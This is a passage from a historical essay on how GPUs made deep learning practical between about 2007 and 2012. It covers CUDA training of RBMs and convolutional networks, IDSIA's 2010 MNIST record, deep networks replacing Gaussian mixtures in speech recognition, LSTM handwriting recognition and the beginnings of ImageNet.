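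In CUDA, the programmer writes a function in an extended version of C, without using triangles or textures, and the card runs it in thousands of parallel threads. The threads are grouped into blocks. Those in the same block can exchange results through a small, fast shared memory and wait for each other, so they can work together to add up a row of numbers, which pixel shaders could only do in repeated passes. CUDA also ran on ordinary gaming cards.

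### Large networks without labels

Raina, Madhavan and Ng, at Stanford, used CUDA to train deep belief nets, which are stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs) that learn from unlabelled data. They ran the training on a GeForce GTX 280, the same model of graphics card that Cireşan and colleagues used in 2010 to set their record for recognising handwritten digits.

The main obstacle was still the time it took to move data to and from the card. Raina and colleagues found that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and attributed 99.5% of that to moving data. That share is too high. The multiplication takes 2 billion operations, and cards of that generation peaked at about a trillion per second, so the arithmetic must have needed at least 2 milliseconds. Moving data could still have taken up to nine-tenths of the time.

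Their design rule was to cross the connection as rarely as possible:

1. Put all the weights in the card's main memory and leave them there until training ends.
2. From time to time, copy a large number of training examples to the card.
3. Take a few of these at a time (192 in their tests) and calculate the weight updates on the card. Each block can handle one example, and each thread one element of it.
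4. Copy the finished weights back.

Steinkraus and colleagues had already followed much the same rule in 2005. With CUDA and a far larger card, it brought much bigger gains. Raina and colleagues measured the time to train a single RBM on a million examples, using a tuned matrix library on both cores of the processor for comparison:

| Weights | Two-core processor | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
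| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
| 36.9 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 45.1 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

They wanted to train on tens of millions of examples. Training the largest RBM on ten million examples would take two weeks on the CPU and less than five hours on the GPU.

This comparison was much fairer than most, but its highest figures should still be read with care. Raina and colleagues explained the rise in speedup from 16 to 68 times by saying that GPUs handle large matrices more efficiently. Their own timings show that most of the rise came from the CPU slowing down. Between the sizes that gave those two figures, the CPU's time per weight rose to 3.6 times what it had been, while the GPU's fell by only about 15%.

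The speed-up of 72 also does not apply to the largest network in the paper, a deep belief net with four hidden layers and 96 million weights. Each group of hidden units was connected to only one patch of the image, and neighbouring patches overlapped, so training used many small matrix products instead of a few large ones. On smaller models of the same type, the GPU was about 10 times as fast as the processor. That was still enough to cut training from several weeks to about a day.

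### Backpropagation in CUDA

Guzhva, Dolenko and Persiantsev (2009) used CUDA for supervised training. In *Multifold Acceleration of Neural Network Computations Using GPU*, they trained several multilayer perceptrons at once with standard backpropagation on a GTX 260 and reported a 50-fold speed-up.

Scherer and Behnke, at the University of Bonn, trained convolutional networks on a GTX 285 GPU in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (December 2009). Backpropagation needs a lot of memory because it has to keep the output and error signal of every unit for every image being processed. Merging each convolutional layer with the pooling layer after it reduced memory use by three-quarters. Their program also kept a narrow strip of the image in shared memory and used each pixel 128 times before replacing it, so the cores rarely had to wait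 for data.

Training on the GPU was 95 to 115 times as fast as on a CPU. One of the largest networks tested, for images of 512 by 512 pixels, took 34 milliseconds per image on the GPU and 3.75 seconds on the CPU. At those speeds, 360 passes through 24,300 images would take three and a half days on the GPU and more than a year on the CPU.

The CPU program used only one of its chip's four cores. If all four had worked perfectly in parallel, the GPU's speed-up would have been between 24 and 29 times. Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig (2010), in *Performance and Scalability of GPU-Based Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported a speed-up of only 2 to 24 times for their own GPU program, depending on the network. Even a 24-fold speed-up cuts a year of training to about two weeks, so by the end of 2009 supervised training of large convolutional networks was feasible for anyone with a gaming card and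 enough programming skill.

### Toronto's first GPU code

Hinton's department in Toronto, which later produced AlexNet, was not among the first to train neural networks on GPUs. In April 2009, *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) still described training RBMs on CPUs. Krizhevsky split each RBM across up to eight networked computers, which exchanged results after every step. Doubling the number of computers nearly doubled the speed. Training his test RBM, which had 8,000 visible and 20,000 hidden units (160 million weights), on 8,000 examples took several minutes at best.

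The department bought its first Nvidia GPUs that same year. DiMarco (2023), who managed its research computing, recalls that work elsewhere had suggested CUDA could be useful for machine learning. The first GPU was a Tesla, a server model that cost many thousands of dollars. The results were promising enough that the department tried gaming cards, the GTX 280 and 285, which were cheap enough that researchers did not have to compete for time on one machine.

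By November, the group had its own software, a free package called *CUDAMat* (Mnih, 2009). It let researchers write matrix calculations in Python, a simple general-purpose language, and run them on a GPU without knowing how the card worked. Mnih reported that it was up to 50 times as fast as two popular tools for ordinary processors, but gave no details of the comparison. Krizhevsky later wrote his own GPU program for convolutional networks, cuda-convnet, and used it for AlexNet.

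### Why the field did not change course

Mnih was surprised that so few machine learning researchers had adopted GPUs, given how much of their work was matrix arithmetic. Those he asked thought the cards were hard to program, and they had some reason to think so, even with CUDA. Raschka notes in *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?* that the convolutional programs of 2006 to 2010 were largely hard-coded and so less flexible than later ones. A researcher who wanted to try a different network might have had to rewrite much of the program.

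The results also gave other researchers little reason to switch. Before CUDA, a tuned library on an ordinary processor gave most of the same speed-up, and the tasks were recognising digits and printed characters, which other methods already did well. Raina and colleagues achieved a much larger speed-up, but they focused on unsupervised learning and reported running times without showing that the bigger networks recognised anything better. Scherer and Behnke trained with labels and had an error of 8.6% on photographs of toys against plain backgrounds, but they left large collections of natural photographs for future work.

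In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, Ng recalls that scaling up neural networks was controversial at the time, as was using GPUs to do it, and that he was "on the fringe". Ian Goodfellow, then an undergraduate, built Ng's first GPU server in his dorm room. Around 2008, Ng says, Yoshua Bengio advised him to work on inventing algorithms instead of scaling up. Ng was writing about 15 years later, after scaling had succeeded, and gives only his side of the conversation. Bengio's advice was reasonable on the evidence then available. Larger models did better in Ng's small experiments, but the clear gains of the previous two years had come from a new training method. In 2010, Bengio's group would get another clear gain from better starting weights.

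## The 2010 digit record set by plain backpropagation on a GPU

The claim that deep learning broke through in 2010, which Jürgen Schmidhuber later championed, is based on a short paper he co-wrote in March of that year. For the paper, Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA trained ordinary multilayer perceptrons on labeled digits using a gaming graphics card. Their best network misread 35 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits, a record for a single system.

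The best MNIST results had come from increasingly elaborate methods, and Cireşan and colleagues asked whether the complexity was necessary. They knew of no published attempt to train very large plain networks on the digits. Vanishing gradients seemed to explain why deep networks did no better than shallow ones, but a network that learns very slowly is hard to distinguish from one that cannot learn unless it is trained for long enough.

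They saw no easy way to shorten the wait on ordinary processors. Splitting a network across several computers lost too much time to communication between them. Special processor instructions that handle four numbers at once could give a fourfold speed-up at most, which was too little.

### Five networks on one card

They trained five networks on a GTX 280, with no pretraining and no convolution:

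| Hidden layers | Units per hidden layer | Weights (millions) | Test error | Lowest test error seen | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000, 500 | 1.34 | 0.49% | 0.44% | 23.4 |
| 3 | 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 | 0.46% | 0.40% | 44.2 |
| 4 | 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 | 0.41% | 0.39% | 66.7 |
| 5 | 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 | 0.35% | 0.32% | 114.5 |
| 9 | 1,000 in each | 8.86 | 0.44% | 0.43% | 107.7 |

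The main result is in the first error column, which gives each network's test error at the point in training where it did best on the original training digits. The next column gives the network's lowest test error at any point in training, but finding that point requires looking at the test answers.

Backpropagation updated the weights after every image. Earlier GPU programs had usually processed hundreds of images at a time, but here the network had to finish updating its weights for one image before it could process the next. Cireşan and colleagues therefore divided up the work within each layer. Each thread multiplied 32 inputs by 32 weights, and a second step added up the partial sums. This suited wide layers, but for the ten-unit output layer the second step used only 3% of the GPU.

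Even the network with nine hidden layers trained successfully, although the Montreal networks of the same period had failed at five without pretraining. The paper does not explain the difference, but the starting weights probably account for much of it. Glorot and Bengio reasoned that the variance of the error signal changes at each layer by a factor of n · Var(w) · slope², where n is the number of units in the layer above. Cireşan and colleagues drew their weights from between −0.05 and 0.05, which gives a variance of 0.05²/3, or about 0.00083. Their activation function, a stretched hyperbolic tangent, has a slope of about 1.14 at zero. For layers of 1,000 units, the factor is 1,000 × 0.00083 × 1.14² ≈ 1.09, whereas the usual starting weights gave only a third. Because 1.09 is close to 1, the error signal starts out at nearly the same strength in every layer.

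So deep plain networks do work, but longer training was not the only thing that separated these from the ones that had failed.

### Distorted digits as training data

The largest network had about 200 weights for every training image, enough to memorise the images instead of learning what distinguishes each digit. Memorising them would have caused overfitting, where a network does well on its training images but worse on new ones. Cireşan and colleagues prevented this by distorting all 60,000 images afresh before each training pass.

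The most important distortion imitates small, uncontrolled movements of the hand. It came from Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, published in 2003, and works as follows:

1. For every pixel, draw a random horizontal shift and a random vertical shift, each between −1 and 1.
2. Smooth the shifts, so that neighbouring pixels move in nearly the same direction.
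3. Multiply them by a constant that sets the strength of the distortion.
4. Give each pixel the brightness found at its shifted position, blending the four nearest pixels if the position falls between them.

In an example from Simard and colleagues, the shift leads to a point three-quarters of the way across and halfway up a square of four pixels. The upper two pixels have brightness 3 and 7, and the lower two have 5 and 9. Three-quarters of the way across, the brightness is 6 on the upper edge and 8 on the lower, so the brightness at the point is halfway between them, 7.

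Cireşan and colleagues also stretched each digit and rotated or slanted it by up to 15 degrees. The limit was 7.5 degrees for 1s and 7s because the two look alike.

Memorising an image lowers the error only if the network sees the same image again, and here it almost never did. The paper's figures for computing speed imply that the best network made between about 1,400 and 2,700 passes through the training set, so it trained on roughly 80 to 160 million digits, nearly all different. To do well on all of them, the network had to learn what the versions of each digit had in common. Ciresan, Meier and colleagues (2010) added to the summary of the September journal version of *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition* that the distorted images were there "to avoid overfitting".

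They did not train the large networks without distortions, so the paper has no direct measure of how much these helped. A follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011), measured the effect on a small network with one hidden layer of 800 units. Over seven random starts, the average error was 1.80% when the network was trained on the original digits and 0.69% when it was trained with distortions. The record network halved the error again. Distortions, a data technique from 2003, thus removed about 1.1 percentage points, and the much larger network that the GPU made practical removed about 0.3.

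The distortions also gave the "plain" networks the benefit of human knowledge about digits, because whoever writes a distortion program has to know which changes leave a digit readable. The networks' design did not itself encode that neighbouring pixels belong together. Hinton's 2006 deep belief net was trained without distortions, so its error of 1.25% is not comparable.

### The time saved

Cireşan and colleagues reported that backpropagation ran 40 times faster on the GPU than on an ordinary processor. The best network trained in 114.5 hours on the GPU, so it would have needed 4,580 hours, or about 190 days, on the processor. Training all five networks took 15 days on the GPU and would have taken more than a year and a half on the processor.

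The figure of 190 days is a little too high by the paper's own numbers, because the card made the distortions only ten times as fast. If the distortions took up 5% of the running time, the total is about 184 days. The comparison program is a bigger source of uncertainty, because the paper does not describe it. If it did not use the instructions that handle four numbers at once, a program that did might have taken as little as seven weeks. That is still a long time to wait for one result, particularly for researchers who expected the network to fail.

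Most of the training time went on reducing the error by the last fraction of a percentage point. Networks with up to 12 million weights got below 1% error after 20 to 30 passes, which took less than two hours. Since the GPU was 40 times faster, the same training would have taken at most 80 hours on an ordinary processor. A researcher with the right starting weights and distortions could therefore have found out in three or four days, without a GPU, that deep plain networks can be trained, although setting the record required one.

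### How secure the record was

In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues had written that their record error rate of 0.39% was not statistically different from the 0.4% of Simard's convolutional network. Cireşan and colleagues called their 0.35% "significantly better" than both but reported no statistical test.

The margin is four or five digits in 10,000. A network with a true error rate of 0.35% will average 35 errors per 10,000 digits, with a standard deviation of about √35, or 6. Two standard deviations either side gives a 95% range of about 23 to 47 errors. The earlier results of 39 and 40 errors are well inside that range.

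This test is too strict for systems that read the same digits, since a badly written 4 is hard for all of them. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, recommend looking only at the digits on which two systems differ. If a is the number that only the older system misreads, and b the number that only the newer one misreads, the older system is worse with 95% confidence when:

a − b ≥ 1.7 · √(a + b)

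The published totals fix a − b but not a + b, which depends on how far the two sets of errors overlap. Against Ranzato's network, a − b is 4. If b is 0, then a is 4 and the right-hand side is 3.4, so the new network passes. If b is 1, then a is 5, the right-hand side rises to 4.2, and it fails. The table shows how much overlap each comparison needs:

| Earlier network | Errors | Gap | How many of the 35 digits the earlier network can have read correctly |
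|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues | 39 | 4 | None |
| Simard and colleagues, as published | 40 | 5 | At most 1 |
| Simard and colleagues, by Keysers's count | 42 | 7 | At most 4 |

The last row comes from Keysers (2007), *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*. Keysers obtained the network's individual answers from Simard and compared its errors with those of three other leading systems, none of them a neural network. Each of the four systems misread between 42 and 63 digits, but only eight digits were misread by all four. Two neural networks would probably share more of their errors than that, but not all of them.

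Keysers had also reached 0.35% before IDSIA did. He used lists of errors to calculate that a majority vote of his four systems would make 35 errors, but he never ran the vote as a program. He put the probability that this was a real improvement on Simard's network at 94%, just short of the usual threshold. Cireşan and colleagues do not mention his result.

The test set is not accurate enough to measure such small differences either. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to pick out 100 suspicious MNIST test labels and showed each image to five people. Fewer than three of the five agreed with the official label for 15 of the images, which is about three times the margin of the record.

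Yadav and Bottou reconstructed 50,000 test digits that MNIST's makers had prepared but never released. Almost every system they tried did slightly worse on these digits, though the ranking hardly changed. Two modern convolutional networks did switch order. The one with 37 errors on the standard test had an error rate of 0.53% on the new digits, and the one with 41 had 0.51%.

The 2010 network therefore matched the best earlier systems, and nobody can tell from these 10,000 digits whether it beat them.

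### Why matching the record was enough

Even a tie supported most of the paper's argument that complicated methods were unnecessary. In 2003, Simard and colleagues had trained a plain network and a convolutional network on the same distorted digits. The plain network made about 70 errors and the convolutional network about 40. They concluded that a plain network could not easily learn the layout of an image from examples, however many distorted ones it was trained on. Seven years later, a bigger plain network made 35 errors, half as many as theirs. That difference passes Yadav and Bottou's test however much the two networks' errors overlap, because a + b is at most 105, which makes the right-hand side at most 17.4, and the gap is 35.

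The results are less clear about whether depth helped. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that performance "clearly profits" from more hidden layers and more units per layer, but in their first four networks the two increased together. The deepest network, with nine hidden layers, did worse than the networks with four and five. The researchers did not try a network of the same size with a single hidden layer, which would have needed about 14,000 units.

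Dan Cireșan and his colleagues concluded that hardware might matter more than algorithms, but added that the future would belong to methods that combined the two. They pointed out that computing power per euro had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that faster hardware let a method from the 1980s catch up with newer ones.

Simard's convolutional network is the best counterexample, because it reached almost the same error in 2003 without a GPU. It had about 130,000 weights, roughly a ninetieth of the number in the 2010 network, judging by its published layer sizes. On this task, a better design achieved about as much as seven more years of hardware progress did for the plain network.

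### Committees of networks

In March 2011 Cireşan and colleagues lowered the error rate to 0.31% by averaging the outputs of seven networks with the same design as the 2010 record network. They trained one on the original digits and each of the others on digits squeezed or stretched to a particular width between 10 and 20 pixels. Individually, the networks had error rates of 0.35% to 0.52%, but they tended to misread different digits, so averaging corrected many of their mistakes. The record again fell by four misread digits.

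Another committee in the same paper needed less computation and is better evidence about the effect of depth. Its seven networks each had a single hidden layer of 800 units and were trained on distorted digits of different widths. Together they had about 4.8 million weights and an error of 0.43%. In 2010, a single deep network with 3.26 million weights had an error of 0.46%, and one with 6.69 million had an error of 0.41%. On MNIST, then, a group of shallow networks did about as well as a deep network of similar total size, though the varied widths gave the group an extra advantage.

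### Beyond digits

Cireşan and colleagues wrote that their approach "obviously holds great promise" for other visual problems, but in 2010 they tested it only on MNIST, a set of labelled digit images available since the 1990s. Each image has a single digit centred on an empty background. The paper has no results on photographs, on hundreds of categories, or on a labelled collection much larger than MNIST.

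Plain networks would have been a poor choice for photographs. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and connecting them all to a first layer of 2,500 units takes 490 million weights, about 40 times as many as in the whole record network. Distorting the training images would also have helped less, because it can make one person's handwritten 7 resemble another's but can't show what a terrier looks like from behind. The IDSIA group turned to convolutional networks for photographs in 2011.

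## Speech and handwriting recognition, 2009–2012

Speech recognition was arguably the first field in which deep networks became the dominant method. They beat the established method on a small benchmark in 2009 and on real voice searches in 2010, and by August 2012 both Microsoft and Google were using them in products. AlexNet did not win the ImageNet contest until that autumn. Another type of neural network had already won three handwriting recognition contests in 2009.

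### The older recogniser

A speech recogniser cuts a recording into short, overlapping slices called frames. A typical frame lasts 25 milliseconds and starts 10 milliseconds after the one before, and 39 numbers describe its sound. Given the frames x, the recogniser looks for the words w that maximise:

p(x|w) · p(w)

The language model supplies p(w), the probability of the words w before considering the sound, and the acoustic model supplies p(x|w), the probability of the sound x given those words.

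Within the acoustic model, a hidden Markov model takes care of the sequence. It treats a word as a row of speech sounds, or phones, and usually splits each phone into three states, for its beginning, middle and end. At every frame the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, so a state can last longer in slow speech. The probability of a path q through the states, together with the sound, is:

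p(x, q) = Π_t p(q_t|q_t−1) · p(x_t|q_t)

The recogniser searches for the path with the highest value. Because people pronounce a phone differently depending on its neighbours, large systems used a separate state for each context and merged those that sounded alike. These merged states are called senones, and a system has hundreds or thousands of them.

The last factor, p(x_t|q_t), measures how well a frame fits a state. For about thirty years, systems computed it with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of many bell-shaped curves, each with its own centre and width. A mixture with enough curves can fit any distribution, and its training is easy to divide among many computers.

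*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the weakness of Gaussian mixtures with points near the surface of a sphere. A centre and a radius describe the sphere, but a mixture needs many small Gaussians to cover its surface. Speech is similar, because a few moving parts of the vocal tract produce all its variety. The usual mixtures also assume that their input values vary independently, so they gain little from being given several neighbouring frames at once.

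Researchers had tried neural networks for speech recognition since the late 1980s, mostly with one hidden layer. In *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (Chang, 2011), a Microsoft feature article, the researcher Dong Yu recalls that Gaussian mixtures then outperformed them on large vocabularies through discriminative training, which adjusts the Gaussian curves to separate right answers from wrong ones.

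### Putting a deep network in the mixture's place

The new systems kept the hidden Markov model and changed only how they scored the frames:

1. An existing recogniser goes through the training speech, whose words are known, and assigns every frame to a state.
2. A network learns to predict the state of a frame from that frame and its neighbours, typically eleven frames in all.
3. During recognition, the network gives p(s|x), the probability of each state s given the sound. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, p(x|s), which is proportional to p(s|x) / p(s).

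The division in step 3 corrects for how common each state is. Suppose silence makes up 30% of the training frames and one state of the sound "t" makes up 1%. For a faint noise, the network gives silence a probability of 0.6 and the "t" state 0.2. Dividing gives 2 for silence and 20 for the "t" state, so the noise fits the "t" state ten times better.

### Phones on TIMIT

Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton presented the first of these results at a workshop in 2009, in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*. They used TIMIT, a benchmark made of recordings of people reading sentences aloud, with 462 speakers for training and 24 others for the main test. TIMIT is small enough for researchers to try many versions of a method. The score is the phone error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra phones divided by the number spoken.

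Their best network had four hidden layers of 2,048 units each and a fifth hidden layer of 128 units. They pretrained it as a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, then trained it with backpropagation. On one GPU of an Nvidia Tesla S1070, each pass through the training set took about 5 minutes during pretraining and 13 minutes during backpropagation. The network's error was 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method. The 23.0% figure was the lowest of several test scores, but the error stayed between 23% and 24% for networks with four or more layers.

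Results on TIMIT alone did not establish that deep networks were better than Gaussian mixtures. Hinton and colleagues list a Gaussian mixture system with an error of 21.7%, lower than that of every deep network using the same standard sound measurements. Networks did better with less processed measurements of the energy in each frequency band. Mixtures handle these measurements badly because the energies in neighbouring bands rise and fall together. An eight-layer network had an error of 20.7% with these measurements, and *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (2010) reported 20.5%, then the best published result for a system not tuned to individual speakers.

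According to *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013), the kind of errors the network made kept researchers interested. Microsoft found that these errors were very different from those of the best single rival system, although the two systems' scores were close.

### Voice search at Microsoft

George Dahl, one of Hinton's students, joined Microsoft as an intern in June 2010. In *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs* (2011), Dahl, Yu and colleagues applied the Toronto method to requests that people spoke into their phones to find businesses and places. The recordings included music, accents and background talk. The team trained the system on 24 hours of speech and counted a request as correct only if the system recognized every word.

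The deep network got 69.6% of requests right, compared with 63.8% for the best Gaussian mixture system trained on the same speech. Another mixture system, trained on 2,100 hours, about a hundred times as much speech, got only 62.9% right. However, that system had no discriminative training, and about a tenth of its automatically collected transcripts were wrong.

The biggest design change was to make the network predict senones directly. Earlier deep networks had predicted the states of phones regardless of context, and many researchers thought thousands of outputs would be too many to train. On a separate development set, the change raised the accuracy of a three-layer network from 64.2% to 69.6%. Even a network with one hidden layer and no pretraining reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for the best mixtures.

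A second hidden layer added almost nothing without pretraining (68.2%) but more than a percentage point with it (69.5%). Five pretrained layers reached 70.3%. A single layer of about 16,000 units, with slightly more weights than the five-layer network, reached only 68.6%. The final increase to 71.8% came mostly from better training labels, which the team produced by using the new recogniser to reassign the frames to states.

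Training took about four days on a Tesla C1060 GPU using the CUDAMat software from Toronto, including 62 hours of pretraining. Dahl and colleagues reported that the GPU was about 30 times faster than the CPU in their setup, so the same training would have taken about four months on the CPU. They did not say how well they had optimised the CPU version.

### Telephone conversations

Yu presented the work to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing in October 2010, and Frank Seide, a researcher there, joined the project. They applied it to Switchboard, a public benchmark of telephone conversations, which let other groups compare results directly. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Seide, Li and Yu trained on about 300 hours of speech and lowered the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%, a reduction of about a third.

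Seide told Chang that he had hoped for a gain of 16 to 20%. Training took about 20 days and produced a slightly better model every few hours. He kept testing each new model as the gain passed 20% and then 30%.

Seide, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, broke the improvement into steps:

| System | Word error rate |
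|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, seeing one frame | 29.4% |
| The same, with five more frames on each side | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers of 2,048 units, about the same number of weights | 19.6% |
| Frames assigned to states again by the new recogniser | 18.6% |
| About two-thirds of the weights set to zero | 18.5% |

All these networks predicted 9,304 senones. Hinton and colleagues later wrote that most of the gain from deep networks came from using neighbouring frames and predicting senones. The Switchboard results suggest a larger role for depth. With both of those advantages but only one hidden layer, the network beat the mixtures by 1.7 percentage points, and spreading the weights over seven layers gained another 6.1. The comparison does not fully separate the causes, because it includes no deep network that was given only one frame.

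The one-third reduction in errors also depended on the baseline. Neither system adapted to the person speaking, although adaptation was standard when a recogniser had time to process a recording more than once. On another Switchboard test, Seide and colleagues measured error rates of 23.6% for Gaussian mixtures and 17.1% for a deep network without adaptation, and 20.4% and 16.4% with it. Adaptation therefore cut the network's relative advantage from 28% to 20%. It helped the network less, probably because the lower layers had already learned to ignore many differences between voices.

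### What pretraining added

All of these record systems used pretraining, but in later tests it helped little when labelled speech was plentiful. On Switchboard it lowered the word error rate by less than one percentage point, and by even less in networks with five or more hidden layers. On the much smaller TIMIT, a six-layer network had an error rate of 22.4% with pretraining and 23.4% without.

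Microsoft also tested whether more training data improved accuracy on the voice searches. According to Hinton and colleagues, adding unlabelled speech for pretraining raised accuracy only from 69.6% to 69.8%, while adding the same amount of labelled speech for backpropagation raised it to 71.7%.

Seide and colleagues then replaced the restricted Boltzmann machines with a simpler method that used labels from the start. They trained a network with one hidden layer for a single pass through the data, inserted another layer below the output, trained again, and continued until the network was deep enough. The resulting networks were slightly more accurate than those pretrained without labels.

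By 2013, Deng and colleagues had concluded that with large labelled datasets, pretraining mainly gave the starting weights a suitable scale, which simpler rules could do as well. They still credited pretraining with triggering the breakthrough. Training was so slow, even on GPUs, that the early researchers could not test which parts of their method mattered and just needed a version that worked.

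### Four groups and two products

In November 2012, researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM set out their shared conclusions in the paper by Hinton and colleagues. It brought together results from the three companies on five large tasks:

| Task | Company | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixture error | Deep network error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | Microsoft | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% |
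| Google voice input | Google | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search | Microsoft | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube | Google | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | IBM | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The deep networks made fewer errors on every task. The largest reduction was a third, and the typical one was smaller. The gains were smallest for YouTube and broadcast news, where the mixture systems adapted to each speaker. Google's mixture system for voice input was trained on far more speech than the network was. The Bing figures are error rates for whole requests, while the others are error rates for words.

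The four groups estimated that GPUs made training 10 to 100 times as fast. Mixtures kept the advantage of being much easier to train on large clusters of ordinary computers. Trained networks were also slow to run, because scoring each frame used nearly all their weights. One system needed 1.6 seconds to process each second of speech. Storing the weights in 8 bits and using fast processor instructions cut this to 0.21 seconds with no loss of accuracy, and using a GPU cut it to 0.066 seconds.

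In June 2012 Microsoft added deep networks to MAVIS, a service that, according to Microsoft's *a breakthrough in speech recognition with deep neural network approach*, lets people search recordings for a word and jump to the point where someone says it. Knies (2012), in *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*, called this the first commercial release of speech recognition using deep networks. He reported 10 to 20% fewer errors than the best mixture systems and about 30% less processing time.

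Google followed within two months. On 6 August, it announced in a post, *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* (Vanhoucke, 2012), that the latest version of Android, its phone software, used a neural network to recognise speech, with over 20% fewer errors. The research behind it, *Application Of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks To Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Jaitly and Nguyen, 2012), still used pretraining, even with 5,870 hours of speech.

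The companies reported these figures themselves, and the switch was not complete. Google's voicemail transcription, launched in 2009, used Gaussian mixtures until around 2015, as Beaufays (2015) recalls in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*.

### Handwriting and LSTM

Alex Graves and colleagues took a different route in handwriting recognition. They used long short-term memory, or LSTM, a recurrent network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had published in 1997 as an answer to vanishing gradients. Each LSTM unit has a memory cell c, which it updates at every step by addition:

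c_t = f_t · c_t−1 + i_t · g_t

Here g_t is the new information, and the gates i_t and f_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of it to add and how much of the old content to keep. A third gate controls how much of the cell's content the rest of the network receives. As the error signal travels back through the cell, it is multiplied only by f_t at each step. If the network learns to keep f_t at 0.99, 37% of the signal is left after 100 steps. In an ordinary recurrent network with sigmoid units and weights of 1, at most a millionth is left after ten steps.

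In *Offline Handwriting Recognition with Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2008), Graves and Schmidhuber used a network that carried its memory across the image both horizontally and vertically. They trained it with connectionist temporal classification, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways a word's letters could be spread along the line. The training data therefore only had to give the text, not where each letter began and ended. The deep networks used for speech, by contrast, depended on an older recogniser to label every frame.

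Their program correctly read 91.4% of the test data from an earlier Arabic handwriting contest, compared with 87.2% for the contest's winner, so it made about a third fewer errors. Neither of its two developers understood Arabic. In 2009, networks of this type won three contests at ICDAR, the main conference on document analysis, for Arabic, French and Farsi handwriting. *ICDAR 2009 Handwriting Recognition Competition* (Grosicki and El Abed, 2009) describes the French contest, in which ten systems read images of single words, with dictionaries of three different sizes.

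These victories came before the large gains in speech and did not depend on unsupervised pretraining, but they had less effect on industry at the time. Google announced LSTM for voicemail transcription in 2015. That September, Sak, Senior and colleagues reported in *Google voice search* (2015) that voice search had moved to connectionist temporal classification.

### Why speech is seldom named as the turning point

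By August 2012, deep learning had produced large measured gains in speech recognition, several groups had reproduced them, and two products used it. Histories of deep learning still usually treat AlexNet as the turning point.

One reason is that Microsoft and Google kept their voice search data private, so outsiders could not repeat the experiments or try to beat the results. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest improvement came on Switchboard, which was public.

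The way the networks entered speech recognition probably mattered more. They replaced one factor in a long formula and left the dictionary, the language model and the search for the best path largely as they were. This made them easy for companies to adopt, but it also made the change hard to see from outside, because phone users would notice only fewer recognition errors. Neural networks had also never quite disappeared from speech research, since some groups had used them for years to supply extra measurements to Gaussian mixtures.

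Speech researchers also had their own conferences and prizes. *Context-Dependent Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, the journal version of the voice search work by the same four researchers, won a 2013 best paper award from the IEEE Signal Processing Society. Vision researchers could accept all these results and still believe that photographs needed hand-designed features.

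Google used image research to introduce even its speech system. Vanhoucke opened the August announcement with the company's YouTube cat experiment and presented the speech recogniser, already running on people's phones, as an example of the practical use of such research.

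## ImageNet and its first two contests, 2009–2011

In 2006 vision researchers had no labelled collection comparable in size to the thousands of hours of transcribed speech that Google had to train on by 2012. ImageNet was an attempt to build one. Entries using hand-designed features won its first two contests, in 2010 and 2011, and no team entered a deep network in either. ImageNet later supplied the training data for AlexNet.

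### Li's plan

Fei-Fei Li had the idea for ImageNet in 2006 and began work on it after joining Princeton University in January 2007. As a doctoral student she had built Caltech 101, a set of 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, and found that recognition programs did better with larger and more varied training sets. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, which draws on Li's memoir, she was struck by an estimate that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object.

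Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. A husky, for example, comes under working dogs, which come under dogs and eventually under mammals. She dropped verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns, which left about 22,000 kinds of things that can be photographed.

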